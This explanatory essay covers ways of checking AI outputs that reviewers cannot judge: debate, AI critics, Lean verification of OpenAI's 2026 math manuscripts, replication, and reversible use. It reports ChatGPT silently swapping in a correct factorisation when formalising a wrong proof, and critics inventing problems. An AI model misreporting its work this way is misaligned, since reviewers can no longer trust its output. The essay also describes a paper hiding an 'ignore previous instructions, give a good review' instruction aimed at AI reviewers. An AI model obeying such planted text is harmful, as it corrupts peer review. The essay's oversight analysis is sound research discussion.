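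In the first experiment in *AI safety via debate* (Irving et al., 2018), the judge was a simple program that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels, and 88.9% when two debaters picked pixels to support rival answers. Later experiments used human judges. In *Debate helps supervise unreliable experts* (Michael et al., 2023), judges answered questions about a long story that only the human debaters could read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% after talking to a single adviser, who might be defending the wrong answer. *Debating with more persuasive LLMs leads to more truthful answers* (Khan et al., 2024) used AI debaters and raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88%.

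These experiments hid a story from the judges, and a quotation from it could often settle the dispute. An oncologist, by contrast, could have a tumour's entire genome in front of her and still not understand it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models to judge stronger ones and found that debate reliably helped judges who lacked the text, but had mixed results when judges had the same information as the debaters.

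Two papers from 2025 deal with this harder problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) addresses arguments so complicated that even an honest debater can't find the flaw. In its method, one AI breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The paper proves that an honest debater can win under certain assumptions, but doesn't test the method on people. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues) estimates how often weaker AI systems could successfully oversee stronger ones in simple games. When the stronger system was 400 points ahead on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, oversight succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and between 9% and 14% in three others. Simple games are only a rough guide to medicine, but these success rates are poor.

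A simpler arrangement is for one model to criticise another's work. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find mistakes in computer code. Reviewers preferred its criticisms to those of paid humans in 63% of cases with naturally occurring mistakes. The model also invented problems, though less often when it worked with a person.

The critic may also share the first model's blind spots, or fall for a trick that a person wouldn't. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* describes a research paper with an instruction hidden in a figure, in tiny text the same colour as the graph. The text told any AI reviewer to ignore its previous instructions and give the paper a good review. The publisher has retracted the paper.

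### When the AI adviser is too persuasive

The main objection to AI-assisted review is that the reviewer comes to depend on what she is supposed to check. If she can't judge the prediction about the drug, she may not be able to judge a critic's explanation of it either, and may believe whichever sounds better.

AI systems are very good at sounding convincing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how far a text conversation changed people's agreement with statements about British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions, who chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters. In another experiment, people could give a charity any part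 of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to an AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People were hardly more likely to feel that a persuader had lied or made things up when a larger share of the persuader's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). An oncologist knows far more about cancer than these participants knew about policy, but she would be nearly as easy to mislead about the genome prediction.

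Supporters of debate can reply that each participant heard from a single, unopposed persuader. If two equally eloquent systems argue, their eloquence may cancel out, leaving the judge to decide on the evidence. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate. This is a good reply when the judge can check the evidence, but if the arguments are about genes she can't interpret, she still has to guess which side is right.

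The AI's advantage also seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. An insurer could therefore make a critic raise one short point at a time and cite the page in the file that supports it.

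The effect on people's opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but that does little to help a patient whose reviewer signs the refusal the same afternoon.

Colorado's August draft would have kept automated decision tools out of reviews, which would have avoided the tools' risks but left reviewers without their help. A better rule would let the reviewer use an AI critic but act only on points she has verified herself. The insurer should also plant errors and measure whether reviewers catch more of them with the critic than without it.

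### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal verification tests an argument mechanically instead of relying on whether it persuades a reviewer. In mathematics, a person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a computer checks that each step follows logically from what came before. An invalid step fails even if it sounds convincing. The reviewer doesn't have to follow the proof, but does have to make sure that it proves the right theorem.

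OpenAI tried this method publicly on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems. An unreleased model had written most of them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Specialists can check any one of these papers, given time, but there are too few top mathematicians to check hundreds at once. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that one professor found even the list of summaries overwhelming.

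OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* said that many of the proofs came with Lean versions and promised more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% have a complete Lean proof. They include one of the most striking results, the model's proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The paper with the proof is 199 pages long, but the Lean statement of the theorem is nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function, so a mathematician can check what the theorem says without reading the whole paper. Someone outside OpenAI has already repeated the computer check.

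The papers without Lean proofs needed ordinary review, and problems appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. It says its own audit found the errors (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*), while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

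More errors may emerge. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. One paper's claim about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two other results from the same release that nobody had confirmed by 10 October, so an error in either could invalidate it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty papers in number theory, considered seven of them notable and found only one that was formally verified.

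In late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. Either the remaining papers are mostly sound or few people have managed to read them. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. She also asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the high-profile results "a serious hallucination". A reader who couldn't follow the proof could not have known which AI system to believe.

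Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have announced the verified papers first so that experts could concentrate on the results most likely to last. OpenAI had been more careful in August, when *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results with Lean proofs and the company took responsibility for their correctness. In October, it described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that those without Lean proofs might contain errors.

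### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker can't check whether the formal statement matches what people meant. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems. Confirming this takes little work for the zeta function because the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. It takes more when a problem needs new definitions, since each of them could be subtly wrong.

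The Lean proof can also differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrated this with the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user could easily have concluded that the original proof was right.

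They found a similar mismatch in the proof OpenAI published in September about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. At one point the paper limits the size of a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean code needs five, so the code proves something weaker there. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen believes the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. But other mathematicians can't assume each step in the paper is sound just because Lean accepted the code.

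ChatGPT helped find this mismatch. In under four minutes, it pointed to the estimate in the paper and the corresponding lines of code, so people could compare the two. This is a good way to use AI because the mathematicians didn't have to accept any of its claims without checking them.

Formal verification would help the insurer much less. A computer could prove that every refusal follows from the written rule "refuse the costly drug unless the patient has tried the cheaper one". But if the rule makes no exception for the mutation that makes the cheaper drug useless, a patient with that mutation will still go without treatment even though the proof is correct. Nobody can write a complete formal description of how a tumour responds to a drug, so no proof can show that the prediction is right. The method works better for software, where a company can at least prove that the system reads every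 page of a file.

### Independent replication

Where no formal test exists, someone else can try to reproduce the result. The insurer could send the tumour sample to a second laboratory and give the resulting data to a system from a different developer. Agreement between the two systems is much weaker evidence if both learned from the same few trials.

The insurer can also compare the predictions with what happens to patients. It could pay for the costly drug for a random tenth of the patients whom the system would refuse, and see within months how many of their tumours shrink. Nobody would have to understand the genetics. But this takes many patients. If none of the first 30 benefit, up to about 10% of the refusals could still be wrong.

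Outsiders need to know about failures as well as successes. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. He also says the claim that single agents solved problems in one attempt is unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the work (Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). A Lean proof can show that a theorem is true without showing how the AI system found it. A deployer has the same problem when a developer presents only its system's best cases.

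Secrecy prevents replication. In late October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used throughout particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists considered whether to release it. They may be well qualified to judge it, but nobody else can check their verdict yet. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, a mathematical advisory group recommended against giving chosen people early access, partly because it lets a company benefit from their reputations. The group preferred open publication with Lean proofs and money for experts to study the results. This seems right, because a company might not choose the people best able to find a mistake.

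### Restricting the system to reversible actions

If nobody can tell in advance whether an output is right, the deployer can use it only for actions that people can undo. Instead of refusing the costly drug, the insurer could pay for two months of treatment, have the hospital scan the tumour and keep paying only if it has shrunk. The oncologist can read the scan even though she can't judge the genome prediction. If a ten-month course costs $200,000, this trial costs $40,000.

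Restricting AI to reversible actions works only if somebody notices a mistake in time. An insurer's refusal to cover cancer treatment looks reversible if the insurer promises to reconsider in three months, but the cancer may spread while the patient waits. Other people may also act on an output before anyone corrects it. OpenAI can withdraw a manuscript in minutes, but mathematicians can't get back the weeks they spent reading it, and they may already have used its result in their own work.

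### Not using the system

The insurer can also decide not to use the system. This makes most sense when a mistake would be severe and irreversible, no check works well, and there is a tolerable alternative. Here the alternative is to pay for the drug whenever the patient's own oncologist prescribes it.

Each refusal saves the insurer $200,000. If a wrong refusal does $2 million of harm, the harm outweighs the savings once more than one refusal in ten is wrong. The insurer doesn't know whether 2% or 20% of refusals would be wrong. Even if it had paid for the drug for 30 patients the system would have refused, and none had benefited, it could barely rule out an error rate of 10%. So it should not let the system refuse anyone, however well the system scores on questions with known answers.

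If the system is right, this caution means that some patients will take an expensive drug with unpleasant side effects for nothing, and the insurer's other customers will pay for it. Not using a system can also lead to deaths when it would have found a treatment that doctors missed. The insurer could keep much of that benefit by letting the system suggest additional treatments for the patient's oncologist to consider.

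The Association for Human Mathematics went further and called on its colleagues to stop working with OpenAI after the October release, which it described as a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. A boycott might persuade the company to publish more carefully, but it would also leave fewer experts to find the errors in papers already public. The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas welcomed the release as the start of "a new era". Mathematicians have time to disagree about this, since an unverified theorem can wait years for someone to check it. A patient with lung cancer can't wait that long, so the insurer has to choose a default for her before anyone knows whether the prediction is right.
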